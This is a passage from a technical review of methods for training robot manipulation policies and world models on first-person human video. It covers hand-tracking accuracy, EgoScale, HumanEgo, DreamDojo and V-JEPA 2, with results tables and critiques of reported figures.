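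Gloves can measure fingers that no camera sees. *Fiber Optic Sensing Glove for High Performance Dexterous Manipulation Capture* (2026) reports average fingertip errors below 5 mm while people handled objects. The paper also cites an error of 15.7 mm during pinching for FSGlove, a glove with motion sensors. FSGlove's developers found it more accurate than a Quest 3 and the commercial MANUS gloves. In *Tactus* (2026), five people handled objects in 16 tasks, and combining glove sensors with camera tracking cut the average error by 34 per cent compared with the camera alone.

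| Tracking source | Test | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video, HaWoR | All joints, HOT3D / ARCTIC | 17.0 / 37.3 mm |
| Ordinary video, MetricHand | All joints, HOT3D / ARCTIC | 8.6 / 17.5 mm |
| Headset, Oculus Quest | Fingertip touching a target | 16 mm |
| Headset, HoloLens 2 | Fingertip touching a target | 15 mm |
| Glove with motion sensors, FSGlove | Fingertips while pinching | 15.7 mm |
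| Glove with optical fibres | Fingertips while handling objects | Under 5 mm |

The tests differ too much for a strict ranking, but only the optical-fibre glove is well within the 6.7 mm tolerance for the bottle cap. Gloves also need a camera or tracker to locate the wrist. For *EgoScale*'s matched human and robot data, wearers used MANUS gloves to track their fingers and Vive trackers to track their wrists.

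### Editing a robot into the picture

Even a perfect hand track isn't a robot command, because it contains no information about force. A robot finger that moves exactly to the surface of a cap will barely touch it. To make the finger press, the controller needs a target slightly inside the cap.

*EgoEngine* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) turns each human video into an artificial robot demonstration. The software builds a simulated copy of the scene, tracks how the object moved, and converts the person's hand motion into robot motion. It then replays the robot motion in the simulation. If the object doesn't follow its recorded path, the software searches for small corrections, and if those fail, it learns a correction by trial and error. The main reward during this learning is *C* − *e*, where *e* is the object's error in position and rotation relative to its recorded pose, and *C* is the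 largest error allowed before the attempt ends.

The software also erases the person's arms from the video, fills in the background and draws the robot in their place, keeping it behind any object that should hide it. A policy can then train on the edited video and corrected actions as if they came from a robot.

In simulation, plain retargeting reproduced only 10 per cent of the demonstrations that Liu and colleagues filmed with Aria glasses. EgoEngine reproduced 90 per cent. They then trained policies for a real robot without any robot demonstrations:

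| Training data | Mustard bottle onto plate | Cube into drawer | Hammer a nail | Water a flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retargeted human video | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| EgoEngine | 40% | 35% | 60% | 70% |
| Teleoperation | 80% | 80% | 25% | 70% |

Most of the gain came from the corrected actions. The average success rate across the four tasks rose from 3 to 43 per cent with the corrections alone, and to 51 per cent when the pictures were also edited to draw a robot over the human hand. Editing the pictures apparently does little good if the movement itself doesn't work.

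The method takes a lot of computing time. One RTX 4090 graphics card produced 2.88 successful demonstrations an hour, so 200 would take almost three days, though several cards could share the work. The software also needs a 3D model of each object, and soft objects such as cloth remain difficult. It couldn't process most of *Ego4D* as it stands.

*EgoMirror* (2026) edits the view from the robot's wrists as well as its head. To train the video generator without filming matched pairs of people and robots, it starts from robot recordings and converts the gripper motions into human hand poses. On five tasks, policies trained on the converted videos performed about as well as those trained on real robot demonstrations.

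### Training on labels that are partly wrong

Li and colleagues accept some label error because, they argue, pretraining mainly has to teach common movements and a wide range of objects. Their robot tests give this some support. After fine-tuning on 1,200 teleoperated demonstrations, the model pretrained on VITRA's labels succeeded in 71.0 per cent of attempts with familiar objects, compared with 32.1 per cent without that pretraining. With new objects and backgrounds, it succeeded in 64.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 10.9 per cent without the pretraining.

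A model pretrained on EgoDex, which uses headset tracking, did worse at picking and placing than one pretrained on a tenth of VITRA, although EgoDex had 50 times as many frames. Variety seems to have mattered more than precise tracking. But the two datasets also differ in their tasks and settings, so the comparison doesn't show how much accurate labels would improve VITRA.

Zhang and colleagues instead make training depend less on labels they distrust. Their model learns by flow matching, in which the network receives a mixture of the labelled action *y* and random noise ε:

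$$x = (1-\tau)\,y + \tau\,\varepsilon$$

When τ is close to 1, the input is almost all noise, and the network can learn only the broad course of the movement. It learns the fine details from examples with little noise. Zhang and colleagues give each source a reliability *q*, which is 1 for robot data and 0.2 for human data, and choose larger values of τ for less reliable sources. On average, the label makes up 40 per cent of the mixture of label and noise for robot data and 22 per cent for human data. They also multiply the error on human actions by 0.2.

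Training also uses a second source of guidance that doesn't rely on the hand track alone. A slowly updated copy of the model receives features of the actual future image, such as the bottle with its cap off. The main model receives only a blurred version of that future and is trained to match the copy's internal features. Even when the fingers are tracked poorly, the future image still shows that the cap came off.

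Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on 24 simulated household tasks after pretraining on about 3,000 hours of human and robot data. The ordinary model succeeded in 52.0 per cent of attempts. Adjusting for reliability raised this to 54.3, the future images raised it to 56.3, and using both raised it to 58.6. With 1,200 attempts per model, the 2.3-point gain from reliability alone could be due to chance, but the combined gain is probably real. With 30,000 hours, the full method was 8.1 points ahead of the ordinary model.

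Reliability values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 gave almost the same result. Using a single value for each source also treats a clear view of an open hand the same as a guess about hidden fingertips. *ACE-Ego-0* (2026) instead learns only from position measurements considered reliable, and weights each time step by its estimated quality.

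## Training robot policies on human hand motion

Once software has estimated the hand movements in a video, developers can train a policy on them much as they would on teleoperation data. Some use co-training, which mixes human and robot recordings in a single training run. Others pretrain on human recordings, then adapt the policy to a robot. Both approaches have produced large gains, but experimental results differ on how much robot data a policy needs before human video helps.

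### From co-training to pretraining

Kareer, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *EgoMimic*, made their human and robot recordings as alike as they could. The demonstrator wore Aria glasses, and the team mounted a second pair on the robot, roughly where a person's eyes would be, above two arms arranged like a person's. They blacked out the hands and robot arms in the images and drew a red line to show which way each was pointing. They also rescaled the human and robot positions separately, so that both had the same average and spread. A shared network then learned by reducing the sum of three errors:

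$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^{\text{human}}_{\text{pose}} + \mathcal{L}^{\text{robot}}_{\text{pose}} + \mathcal{L}^{\text{robot}}_{\text{joint}}$$

The two pose terms measure errors in predicting where the human hand or the robot's gripper will go. The last term measures errors in the robot's predicted joint angles, which are the commands that move the arms. Human video has no robot joint angles, so it can improve the robot's movements only through the layers that all three predictions share.

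The robot put objects in a bowl, folded clothes and packed groceries. Adding human recordings improved its performance by 34 to 228 per cent relative to robot data alone, and an extra hour of human recordings helped more than an extra hour of teleoperation. But the human recordings showed the same tasks the robot performed, filmed with the same kind of camera, so they were very different from the footage in *Ego4D*.

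Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) pretrained *EgoVLA* on about 500,000 pairs of images and hand movements from four datasets, including HOI4D and HOT3D. The model predicts the wrist's pose and 15 numbers that summarise how the fingers bend in MANO, an adjustable hand model. For fine-tuning, the team converted the robot's recordings into the same format by finding the human hand pose that put the fingertips where the robot's were. A small network converts the model's predictions back into commands for the robot's fingers.

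In tests on a simulated humanoid with 100 demonstrations per task, pretraining on human data raised the average success rate from 65 to 78 per cent on seven short tasks and from 27 to 46 per cent on five longer ones. More than half of the gain on the short tasks came from flipping a mug, where success rose from 4 to 59 per cent, while success at pouring balls fell slightly. With unfamiliar backgrounds, pretraining raised the average on the short tasks from 51 to 69 per cent.

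*Being-H0* (2025) converts hand movements into tokens, numbered codes that a language model can handle like words, and trains one network on text, images and motion from more than 1,000 hours of human activity. It adds a stage to reconcile footage from different cameras, since the network has to learn three-dimensional distances from flat pictures. A successor, *Being-H0.7* (2026), pretrains on a mixture of human and robot movements.

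### EgoScale's three stages

In February 2026, *EgoScale* reported results from 20,854 hours of human video, about 20 times as much as earlier studies of this kind had used. The video covers 9,869 scenes and 6,015 tasks, such as potting plants, cleaning shoes and assembling boxes. Shops and consumer goods make up a fifth of the footage, and homes less than a tenth. Software estimated the hand movements in most of the footage, and the 829 hours of EgoDex supplied more accurate hand-movement data.

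The model is a vision-language-action (VLA) model with a separate network that generates actions. Human video has no robot joint positions, so the team filled the joint-position input with a learned placeholder. The same part of the network predicts wrist motion for people and for every robot. Small adapter networks handle the differences between robot hands.

Training had three stages:

1. **Pretraining** on the human video took 100,000 steps on 256 graphics processors, with the whole model free to change.
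2. **Mid-training** used 344 tabletop tasks, with about 30 human and 5 robot recordings of each, or 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. People and robot had matching head and wrist cameras, and the same gloves and trackers recorded the human demonstrations and steered the robot. The team froze the vision-language part and updated the image encoder and the action network.
3. **Post-training** on teleoperated demonstrations of the target task took 10,000 steps.

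The robot was a Galaxea R1 Pro, a wheeled humanoid, with two 22-joint Sharpa Wave hands. Its five tasks were to roll up a T-shirt and put it in a basket, separate one card from a deck and sort it by colour, move fruit with tongs, unscrew a bottle cap, and transfer liquid between tubes with a syringe. The team recorded 20 robot demonstrations for the shirt and 100 for each of the other tasks.

The researchers trained each version of the model twice from different random starting points and tested each result 10 times per task, so most averages are based on 20 attempts. For the bottle task, the main text and an appendix both describe four attempts on each of four bottles, or 16 per trained model, but the appendix gives the total as 12.

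The team scored both success, which requires finishing the whole task, and completion, which gives partial credit. On the bottle task, the robot gets 0.1 for grasping the bottle, 0.5 for at least three continuous turns, 0.2 for removing the cap and 0.2 for putting it on the table. It can therefore score 0.6 without removing the cap.

Pretraining followed by mid-training raised the average success rate by 54 per cent over a model with neither. The paper does not state whether this is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points, but points seem more likely. Pretraining alone improved average completion by "over 55%", to 0.71. If that were a relative gain, the model without pretraining would have scored about 0.46, well above the 0.30 scored by a model pretrained on 1,000 hours.

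Pretraining without mid-training also did better on most tasks than mid-training without pretraining. Thousands of hours of noisy footage from shops and workshops evidently helped more than 54 hours of carefully matched recordings, at least when the robot also had many demonstrations of the task itself.

### A scaling law with the wrong units

To test the effect of the amount of human video, the team pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, then fine-tuned each one without mid-training. Average task completion rose from 0.30 with the smallest set to 0.71 with the largest, a little under 0.1 for each doubling of the video. The models pretrained on 1,000 and 2,000 hours began to overfit, and their validation loss stopped falling or rose again as training continued.

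The team measured this loss on 2,000 human videos held back from training. At 20 moments in each, they averaged 16 predictions of the next movement and took the mean squared error against the labelled wrist and hand actions. *EgoScale* prints a formula for the lowest loss *L* reached with *D* hours of video:

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln(D)$$

The formula can't be right as printed, because a squared error is never negative, but the formula gives negative values above about 3,000 hours, including for three of the five models it describes.

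| Pretraining video | *L* with *D* in hours | *L* with *D* in thousands of hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.0033 | 0.0240 |
| 2,000 hours | 0.0012 | 0.0219 |
| 4,000 hours | −0.0009 | 0.0198 |
| 10,000 hours | −0.0036 | 0.0171 |
| 20,000 hours | −0.0057 | 0.0150 |

Rounding doesn't explain the negative loss, because even the most favourable values that round to the printed ones, 0.0245 and 0.0025, give about −0.0003 at 20,000 hours. The team most likely fitted the line with *D* in thousands of hours but described it as hours. If so, the points in the paper's plot of loss against data should run from about 0.024 down to 0.015.

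The fit has an R² of 0.9983, where 1 would mean that the line passed through every point. A high R² is less impressive with only five points and two adjustable numbers in the line. Even with *D* in thousands, the line reaches a loss of zero at about three million hours, less than a third of what JD.com hopes to collect. The loss must level off before then, but the results from five models trained on up to 20,000 hours don't indicate where.

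The team also found that validation loss closely tracked the robot's performance, and concluded that developers could use it to predict how well a policy will work. This conclusion also rests on five models. Both measures improved as the amount of video grew, so anything else that changed steadily with the amount of video would have tracked performance just as well. A more useful test would compare models trained on the same number of hours but with different validation losses.

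### Learning from one robot demonstration

Mid-training mattered most when the robot had almost no demonstrations of the new task. *EgoScale* tested two tasks that were not in the mid-training data. For folding a shirt, the model received one robot demonstration and 100 human demonstrations filmed to match the robot's view. For unscrewing bottles, it received one robot demonstration and 100 human demonstrations for each of three bottles.

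The model scored 0.88 on the shirt and 0.55 on the bottles. Models that skipped either the large-scale pretraining or the mid-training failed at both tasks. The human pretraining data covered a wide range of movements but included no robots, and the mid-training data, which did include a robot, totaled only 54 hours of activity. A single demonstration apparently wasn't enough to compensate for missing either stage.

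The main text calls these scores success rates, but the appendix describes the scoring for these two tasks as partial credit for completion. If the appendix is right, a score of 0.55 doesn't mean that the robot opened 55 per cent of the bottles. The tasks were also less new than they may sound. The *EgoScale* project page shows that mid-training included folding towels, and the team attribute the result to movements that the old and new tasks share.

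Other experiments support using matched recordings. In *World In Your Hands* (2025), the robot data came from tidy scenes with one object and few starting positions. Adding 800 human clips of the same task in cluttered scenes helped the robot handle starting positions it hadn't seen.

Human and robot demonstrations also have to match in how the task is done. When Punamiya and colleagues co-trained policies to pack groceries, one robot performed worse with the human data. The people opened the bag with both hands before filling it, but that robot's operators propped it open with one gripper and filled it with the other. The team suspect that the two methods gave the policy conflicting examples. Another robot's demonstrations used the same method as the people's.

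### Fingers and other hands

*EgoScale* also compared descriptions of human movement for use in pretraining. Policies pretrained on wrist motion alone did poorly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too early. Adding fingertip positions helped on some tasks, but small errors could turn into impossible finger positions when a network converted them to joint angles, and the robot then lost its grip on a card or a cap. Retargeting the whole hand to the robot's 22 joints gave the most consistent results.

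This comparison somewhat favours the joint format, because its labels described the joints of the same model of hand that the team used in the tests. The extra detail might add little for a robot with simple grippers.

The pretrained model was also useful for a very different hand. The Unitree G1 is a humanoid with shorter arms and three-fingered hands with seven degrees of freedom. The team added some G1 recordings to the mid-training data and gave the robot its own adapter networks. They then tested it on putting a pen in a bin and on stacking dishes in a rack, which required passing each plate from one hand to the other. On both tasks, its success rate was more than 30 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on the same G1 data without human pretraining. What the model learned from human fingers was therefore not specific to a five-fingered hand, though applying it to the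 G1 required recordings from that robot.

### Why robot pretraining can make human video useful

*EgoScale* starts with human video and adds robot data later. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, instead starts with π0.5, a VLA that Physical Intelligence had trained on many robots, and fine-tunes it on human video mixed with equal amounts of robot data from the most similar tasks. The human video totaled 14 hours across four tasks. The researchers treated the person as one more kind of robot and did not disguise human hands in the images.

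The human video included examples that the robot data lacked. Robots had put eggs into cartons, but only people had sorted them by colour. Fine-tuned on robot data alone, the model placed 57 per cent of eggs correctly, little better than chance. Adding the human video raised this to 78 per cent. It also raised success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen from 32 to 71 per cent, and at tidying a dresser in an unfamiliar bedroom from 25 to 50 per cent. Each figure comes from 20 to 40 attempts, and the dresser improvement is only about two standard errors above zero, so it is much less certain than the spice rack improvement.

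The team then repeated the experiment with models pretrained on less varied robot data, measured by the number of scene-task combinations. With no robot pretraining, or a quarter of the full variety, human video didn't help. On the dresser task, even half the variety brought no gain, and the human video may have done some harm. Clear gains appeared at three-quarters and grew when the team added recordings from other types of robot. For sorting eggs, more robot pretraining barely helped the model trained only on robot data, because that data never demonstrated the sorting rule, but it greatly increased how much the model learned from human video.

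Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues think that varied pretraining teaches a model to represent a task in the same way whether a person or a robot is doing it. They plotted the model's internal features for human and robot images. Without robot pretraining, the two sets of features formed separate clusters, which increasingly overlapped as pretraining became more varied. A network that represents a person holding a brown egg and a robot holding one similarly can apply what it learns about one to the other. The plots are only suggestive, because more varied pretraining could produce both the overlap and the better performance without one causing the other.

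The team sorted failures into errors of reasoning, such as putting an object in the wrong place, and errors of dexterity, such as dropping it. Adding human video mostly reduced errors of reasoning. The table shows how often each type occurred, in per cent, before and after the addition.

| Task | Reasoning errors | Dexterity errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing a table | 39 → 13 | 61 → 65 |
| Tidying a spice rack | 39 → 6 | 29 → 23 |
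| Tidying a dresser | 62 → 23 | 12 → 26 |
| Sorting eggs | 52 → 50 | 43 → 15 |

Dexterity errors in the dresser task probably rose because the robot now got far enough to fumble the necklace. The eggs are an exception, since human video mainly helped the robot place them more carefully. The team concludes that transferring dexterity remains an open problem.

In *EgoScale*, by contrast, human video helped with tongs, cards and syringes. The data may explain much of the difference. *EgoScale* used more than a thousand times as much human video and a robot with humanlike fingers, while Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues used grippers and didn't label the opening and closing of the human hand.

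Fine-tuning on human video worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on a similar amount of data from the target robot for two of three tasks, sorting eggs (5 hours of video) and tidying the dresser (3 hours). For clearing a table, the target robot's data was much better, with a score of 65 per cent against 25 per cent for human data alone. Data from a different robot arm also fell short on that task, so part of the gap comes from using data from a different body, whether human or robot.

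### Half an hour of video and no robot data

In *HumanEgo*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained policies without robot pretraining or robot demonstrations. For each task, one person wearing Aria glasses recorded about 45 demonstrations, totalling 30 minutes. A two-armed robot succeeded in 92.5 per cent of its attempts across four tasks, with 40 attempts at each. The tasks were putting a croissant on a plate, restacking three cups, turning a crank three times, and watering flowers by holding a spray head with one arm and opening the tap with the other.

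This seems to contradict the finding that a model needs varied robot pretraining before human video helps. But Wang, He and colleagues removed most of the difference between person and robot by editing the images, so the network didn't have to learn to ignore it. Software erases the person's arm from each image and draws a simple gripper between the thumb and index finger. When the policy runs, the software does the same to the robot's arm.

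The policy receives a list of numbers for each hand and object, which the team calls an interaction-centric token. It contains the object's pose and the poses of both hands relative to the object. If the fingers are 3 cm above a croissant, the relative poses are the same for a person or a robot, whichever way the camera points. Only the object's own pose still depends on the camera.

In tests on the flower-watering task, a policy trained on raw human images succeeded in 7.5 per cent of attempts. Erasing the arm and drawing the gripper raised this to 20 per cent, and training on images of the actual robot raised it to only 32.5 per cent. Adding the relative poses to the raw human images gave 85 per cent, and the full system reached 95 per cent. The robot's unfamiliar appearance was evidently a smaller obstacle than the difficulty of judging distances from an image.

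The method also did better than teleoperation with the same collection time. A standard policy trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation averaged 51.2 per cent across the four tasks. This comparison varied both the data and the policy, so the team also trained their own policy on 30 minutes of teleoperation for the croissant task. It succeeded in 65 per cent of attempts, compared with 95 per cent when trained on 30 minutes of human video. The human video contained more varied movements and less waiting, which probably explains the difference.

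The same trained policies worked on two other makes of robot arm once the team had measured where the camera was relative to each arm. But the system describes a grasp only as open or closed, and it assumes that an object stays fixed in the hand once grasped, so it can't represent a slip or a change of grip. Its accuracy levels off at about a centimetre. The team did train a policy to unscrew a bottle cap for their demonstration videos but report no success rate for it.

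Training on human hand motion also depends heavily on good hand tracking. Aria glasses estimate depth by comparing the views from two side cameras. When Wang, He and colleagues replaced this tracking with software that uses only the main colour camera, success on the croissant task fell from 95 per cent to 45 per cent with the best program, 32.5 per cent with another and zero with a third. The single-camera programs' estimates of the hand's depth were off by 5 to 11 cm. Most of the footage in *Ego4D* comes from a single lens, so half an hour of it would be much less useful than half an hour of Aria footage.

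### What fails with everyday video

In all these co-training experiments, people performed set tasks for the camera. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (Li, Prakash et al., 2026) instead used 532 Ego-Exo4D videos of people cooking, who moved naturally and weren't doing the robot's tasks. Fixed cameras had also filmed the cooks, so the team could locate each right hand from several angles. This gave 28 hours of video with far better labels than a head camera alone can provide.

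They combined the human video with robot demonstrations of six tasks, including stacking, pouring and pulling out a book, and tested each policy on new objects against new backgrounds. The robot data came from 3, 5 or 10 settings, with 50 demonstrations of each task per setting. With three settings, adding human video raised the average success rate from 12.0 to 41.7 per cent. With five, the rate rose from 32.5 to 53.6 per cent, and with ten, from 53.6 to 66.1 per cent. Policies trained on five settings with human video therefore did as well as those trained on ten without it, using 250 fewer robot demonstrations per task.

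These gains depended on several choices. The table shows how the average changed when the team altered one of them, using robot data from three settings.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.5% |
| Hand labels from HaWoR, using the head camera alone | 24.7% |
| EgoDex in place of the cooking videos | 19.4% |
| Same action layers for people and robot | 17.5% |
| Extra training to make human and robot features alike | 16.6% |
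| Each image condensed into a single list of features | 14.7% |
| No human video | 12.0% |

The averages vary a lot from task to task, so the order of the middle rows isn't reliable. But several versions that use human video do barely better than one that uses none, including designs that had worked when people imitated the robot's tasks.

Li, Prakash and colleagues argue that using all the same layers for human and robot data can make a network output the wrong movement. Suppose a spatula lies in the same place in a human image and a robot image. If the network represents both images identically and uses the same layers to turn that representation into actions, it has to output the same movement for both. This works if the person is demonstrating the robot's task, but if a cook is reaching past the spatula for the salt, the correct movements differ and the network can't output both. Their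 method therefore shares the image encoder but uses separate layers to read and produce human and robot actions. It also draws equal numbers of examples from the two sources so that the larger human set doesn't dominate training.

Differences in pretraining may explain why this advice seems to contradict treating a person as just another robot. The team trained most of their network from scratch, and Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues also found that simply mixing human and robot data brought no benefit when the model had little or no pretraining. A heavily pretrained model may be able to tell from the image and instruction which behaviour to produce. Nobody has yet tested this by running both methods on the same everyday footage.

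Camera differences can also cancel the benefit of human video. The human camera had a much wider view than the robot's, so a spatula looked smaller in the human video. On a test of picking up a spatula, robot data alone gave 26.2 per cent success. Adding human video with a badly mismatched scale gave 25.0 per cent, a moderate mismatch gave 40.0 per cent, and a proper match doubled the success rate of robot data alone. Matching the scale needs only some arithmetic and a better-placed robot camera.

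Poor hand labels are harder to fix. On these cooking videos, HaWoR placed the joints an average of 186 mm from their true positions, compared with 17 to 37 mm in the laboratory tests by Bai and colleagues. As in those tests, most of the error was in the hand's position, and its shape was accurate to about 16 mm. To test whether this error explained the weaker results, Li, Prakash and colleagues added similar errors to their good labels. Success on two tasks fell from 48.3 per cent to 30.0 per cent with half the typical error, and to 20.0 per cent with the full amount.

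The team also looked for evidence that the robot had learned the cooks' movements, as well as what kitchen objects look like. On five of the six tasks, the policies trained without human video always reached the right object, and when they failed, they missed by a few centimetres. Adding human video often corrected these misses, raising success from 29 to 83 per cent. But the team examined only settings where human video had already made a significant difference, so that gain is inflated. On pouring, the most complex task, they could not tell whether any movement had transferred.

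Tracking the held object instead of the hand may avoid some of the problems with using hand motion. In *Developing Vision-Language-Action Model from Egocentric Videos*, Yoshida, Kurita and colleagues (2025) tracked how objects moved and turned in *Ego4D* and three other collections, and used each object's path in place of a robot gripper's path. Their software rejects a clip if the object appears to move with the background, a sign that nobody is holding it and only the camera is moving. This and a check for implausibly long paths reduced the set from 124,559 clips to 45,157. A model pretrained on the remaining clips succeeded over 20 per cent more often than one trained from scratch. The paths contain no information about the grip, so the robot still had to learn from its own demonstrations when to open and close its gripper.

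## Training world models on first-person video

World models can learn from everyday video even where hand tracking fails, because every recording already contains what they have to predict, the frames that come next. A world model takes the current state of a scene, *s*, and an action, *a*, and samples a possible next state:

$$s_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The state is usually one or more video frames. The model samples one possible future because the frames rarely determine what will happen next. A hand above a bottle might grasp the cap or push the bottle aside, and a model that output the average of these two futures would produce a blurry image.

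Many recent world models start from a pretrained video generator and learn by flow matching, in this case turning random noise into video in small steps. The network *u* receives a mixture *x* of the compressed future frames *y* and noise ε, and learns the direction from the frames to the noise:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert u(x, \tau, c) - (\varepsilon - y)\rVert^2$$

Here τ is the share of noise in the mixture, and *c* stands for the frames so far and the action. As in patch-filling, the error weights all parts of the picture equally, so the table contributes far more to it than a bottle cap does.

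A model can also train on video without action data, but then it learns only how scenes usually continue. If hands near bottles usually open them in the training video, the model may predict that the cap will come off regardless of what the robot does. This is a problem when a robot is choosing between two movements, because it needs a prediction for each one.

### Filling in the missing actions

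One solution is to record the wearer's movements while filming. Bai, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Body Conditioned Egocentric Video Prediction*, trained the model PEVA on Nymeria, which pairs about 300 hours of first-person video with 3D body poses. PEVA receives past frames and the change in the wearer's pose, and predicts what the wearer will see. *Ego-centric Predictive Model Conditioned on Hand Trajectories* (2025) later reported better frame prediction than PEVA with the same training data. But very little first-person video comes with body poses, so this approach can't use most of the large collections.

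Latent actions are a way to estimate the missing action from the video alone. For the bottle clip, the method works like this:

1. An encoder receives two successive frames and compresses the change between them into a code, which is a short list of numbers.
2. A decoder receives the first frame and the code, and has to rebuild the second frame.
3. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's error. The first frame already shows the bottle and the table, so the code is most useful if it describes what moved.
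4. Researchers run the trained encoder on all their video and give the codes to the world model as if they were recorded actions.
5. They fine-tune the world model on a smaller set of robot recordings, so that it responds to real commands.

Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamDojo*, use a training error that can be written as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(f_{t+1} \mid f_t, \hat a_t) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(\hat a_t \mid f_t, f_{t+1}) \,\Vert\, p(\hat a)\big)$$

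The first term is small when the decoder rebuilds frame *f*ₜ₊₁ well from frame *f*ₜ and the code *â*ₜ. The second penalises codes that differ greatly from a fixed random distribution, which limits how much detail they can carry. The code's size also limits the detail, since the code has only 32 numbers and a colour frame of 320 by 240 pixels has 230,400.

Head movement can take up much of the code's limited space. *EgoWAM* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that in videos of people placing cups on saucers, the wearer's head turned by about 4.7 degrees in a second. If a 320-pixel-wide picture covers 90 degrees, this turn shifts the middle of the scene about 13 pixels sideways and changes most of the frame. A bottle cap 15 pixels across covers about 0.2 per cent of the frame, and when it turns, only its ridges and printing move. A code that describes the head's movement therefore helps the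 decoder much more than one that describes the cap's.

A robot with a fixed camera has no command to match a code that describes camera movement. The same twist of a cap may also get two different codes if one wearer looked up while doing it. Gao and colleagues show frames from different datasets that have very similar codes and show people and robots making the same movement. These examples suggest that some codes carry over from one body to another, but they don't measure how much of a typical code describes camera movement.

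### DreamDojo

DreamDojo, developed by NVIDIA with several universities, applies latent actions to 44,711 hours of first-person video. Of these, 43,827 hours are crowdsourced recordings from homes, shops, factories, schools and offices. EgoDex makes up most of the rest, and people wearing tracking gloves at a laboratory table recorded the remaining 55 hours.

Gao and colleagues say the mixture has 2,000 times as many scenes as the most varied robot dataset. They seem to get that figure by counting each of the 1.135 million crowdsourced clips as a separate scene. Elsewhere they count more than 9,869 unique scenes, about 17 times as many as DROID's 564. The 9,869 scenes and 6,015 tasks match the counts in *EgoScale*, another NVIDIA project, so the two projects probably share footage.

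The team trained the latent-action encoder and decoder on these videos and on recordings from four kinds of robot. They then trained versions of the world model with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters, starting from NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos-Predict2.5. The generator compresses every four frames into one step, and the model receives only the four codes for that step, which keeps later actions from influencing earlier frames. An extra loss term compares the predicted change from one step to the next with the real change, which helps objects keep their shape.

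DreamDojo adapts its model to a robot by replacing the first layer that reads the latent actions with one that reads the robot's joint movements, then fine-tuning the whole model on that robot's recordings. The robot's commands therefore enter where the latent actions used to, and nobody has to translate individual latent actions into commands.

The main tests used a Fourier GR-1 humanoid handling objects like those in the human videos but absent from its own training recordings. The team compared predicted and real video by PSNR, or peak signal-to-noise ratio:

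$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the average squared pixel error, so a higher score is better. The table shows scores after pretraining on either the laboratory footage or EgoDex, followed by the same robot training.

| Pretraining on human video | Laboratory objects | EgoDex objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.58 | 19.95 |
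| Video without actions | 20.80 | 19.92 |
| Latent actions | 20.91 | 20.34 |
| Recorded hand movements | 20.96 | 20.47 |

Latent actions gave three-quarters to nine-tenths of the improvement that recorded hand movements gave, and they required no special equipment. The improvements were small, with latent actions reducing squared pixel error on the EgoDex objects by about 9 per cent.

The results give less support for the value of training on 44,000 hours of video. On a test modelled on the crowdsourced videos, pretraining on the 55 hours of laboratory footage raised PSNR from 18.27 to 18.62. Adding EgoDex raised it to 18.71, and adding the crowdsourced footage, 98 per cent of the total, raised it only to 18.72. The laboratory footage accounted for at least two-thirds of the gain on all four tests scored with PSNR. Each version trained for the same number of steps and drew equally from its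 datasets, so a longer run might make better use of the crowdsourced video. PSNR also depends heavily on the background, and could fail to reflect a real improvement in how objects move.

Twelve volunteers directly compared videos of new scenes made by editing the backgrounds. For physical correctness, they preferred the smaller DreamDojo to a version trained without human video 62.5 per cent of the time, and preferred the larger DreamDojo to that same version 73.5 per cent of the time. The larger model's size probably explains part of its lead. Gao and colleagues report that DreamDojo still struggles with uncommon actions such as slapping and fast waving.

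### Testing policies and choosing actions

Developers can use a world model to test a policy without running the robot. The policy chooses an action from an image, the world model predicts the next images, and the policy acts again on those. Gao and colleagues tested checkpoints, versions of a policy saved at different points in training, on packing fruit into a bag. They ran each checkpoint in 20 real scenes and in DreamDojo's predictions of the same scenes, and people scored both sets of runs by the number of fruits packed.

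The real and predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.995, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and the predictions ranked the checkpoints almost correctly. But a constant error doesn't lower the correlation. If three checkpoints succeed 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the time and the model predicts 40, 60 and 80, the correlation is exactly 1. DreamDojo's predicted success rates were often too high because it had trouble generating subtle failures. It may therefore be good enough to pick the best checkpoint, but not to decide whether that checkpoint is reliable enough to use. The test covered only one task and one type of policy.

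To plan, the robot compares several possible actions before it moves. The team had five checkpoints propose actions and used DreamDojo to predict the result of each. Another network estimated how much of the current step remained in each predicted video, and the robot carried out the action that seemed to bring the step closest to completion. In one group of checkpoints, this raised the success rate by 17 per cent over the best single checkpoint and to nearly double the rate from choosing proposals at random. Planning requires fast predictions, so the team trained a version of the smaller model that generates about 11 frames a second instead of fewer than three.

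*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that plans without generating video. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture. An encoder turns video into features, and a second network predicts the features of missing or future parts. The model can leave out details it can't predict, such as the exact pattern of light on a bottle.

After pretraining on video without actions, the team trained an action-conditioned version on less than 62 hours of robot recordings from DROID. The user gives the robot a photograph of the goal, and the planner looks for the actions whose predicted features, *ẑ*, come closest to the photograph's features:

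$$a^* = \arg\min_a \lVert \hat z(a) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert$$

Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects this way, without any training data from those laboratories.

V-JEPA 2 is weak evidence that first-person video in particular is useful for training, because it trained on more than a million hours of general internet video, most of which is probably not first-person. It still scored 39.7 per cent on the first-person benchmark EPIC-KITCHENS-100 at predicting the camera wearer's next action within five guesses, beating earlier systems built for that task.

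### Errors at contact

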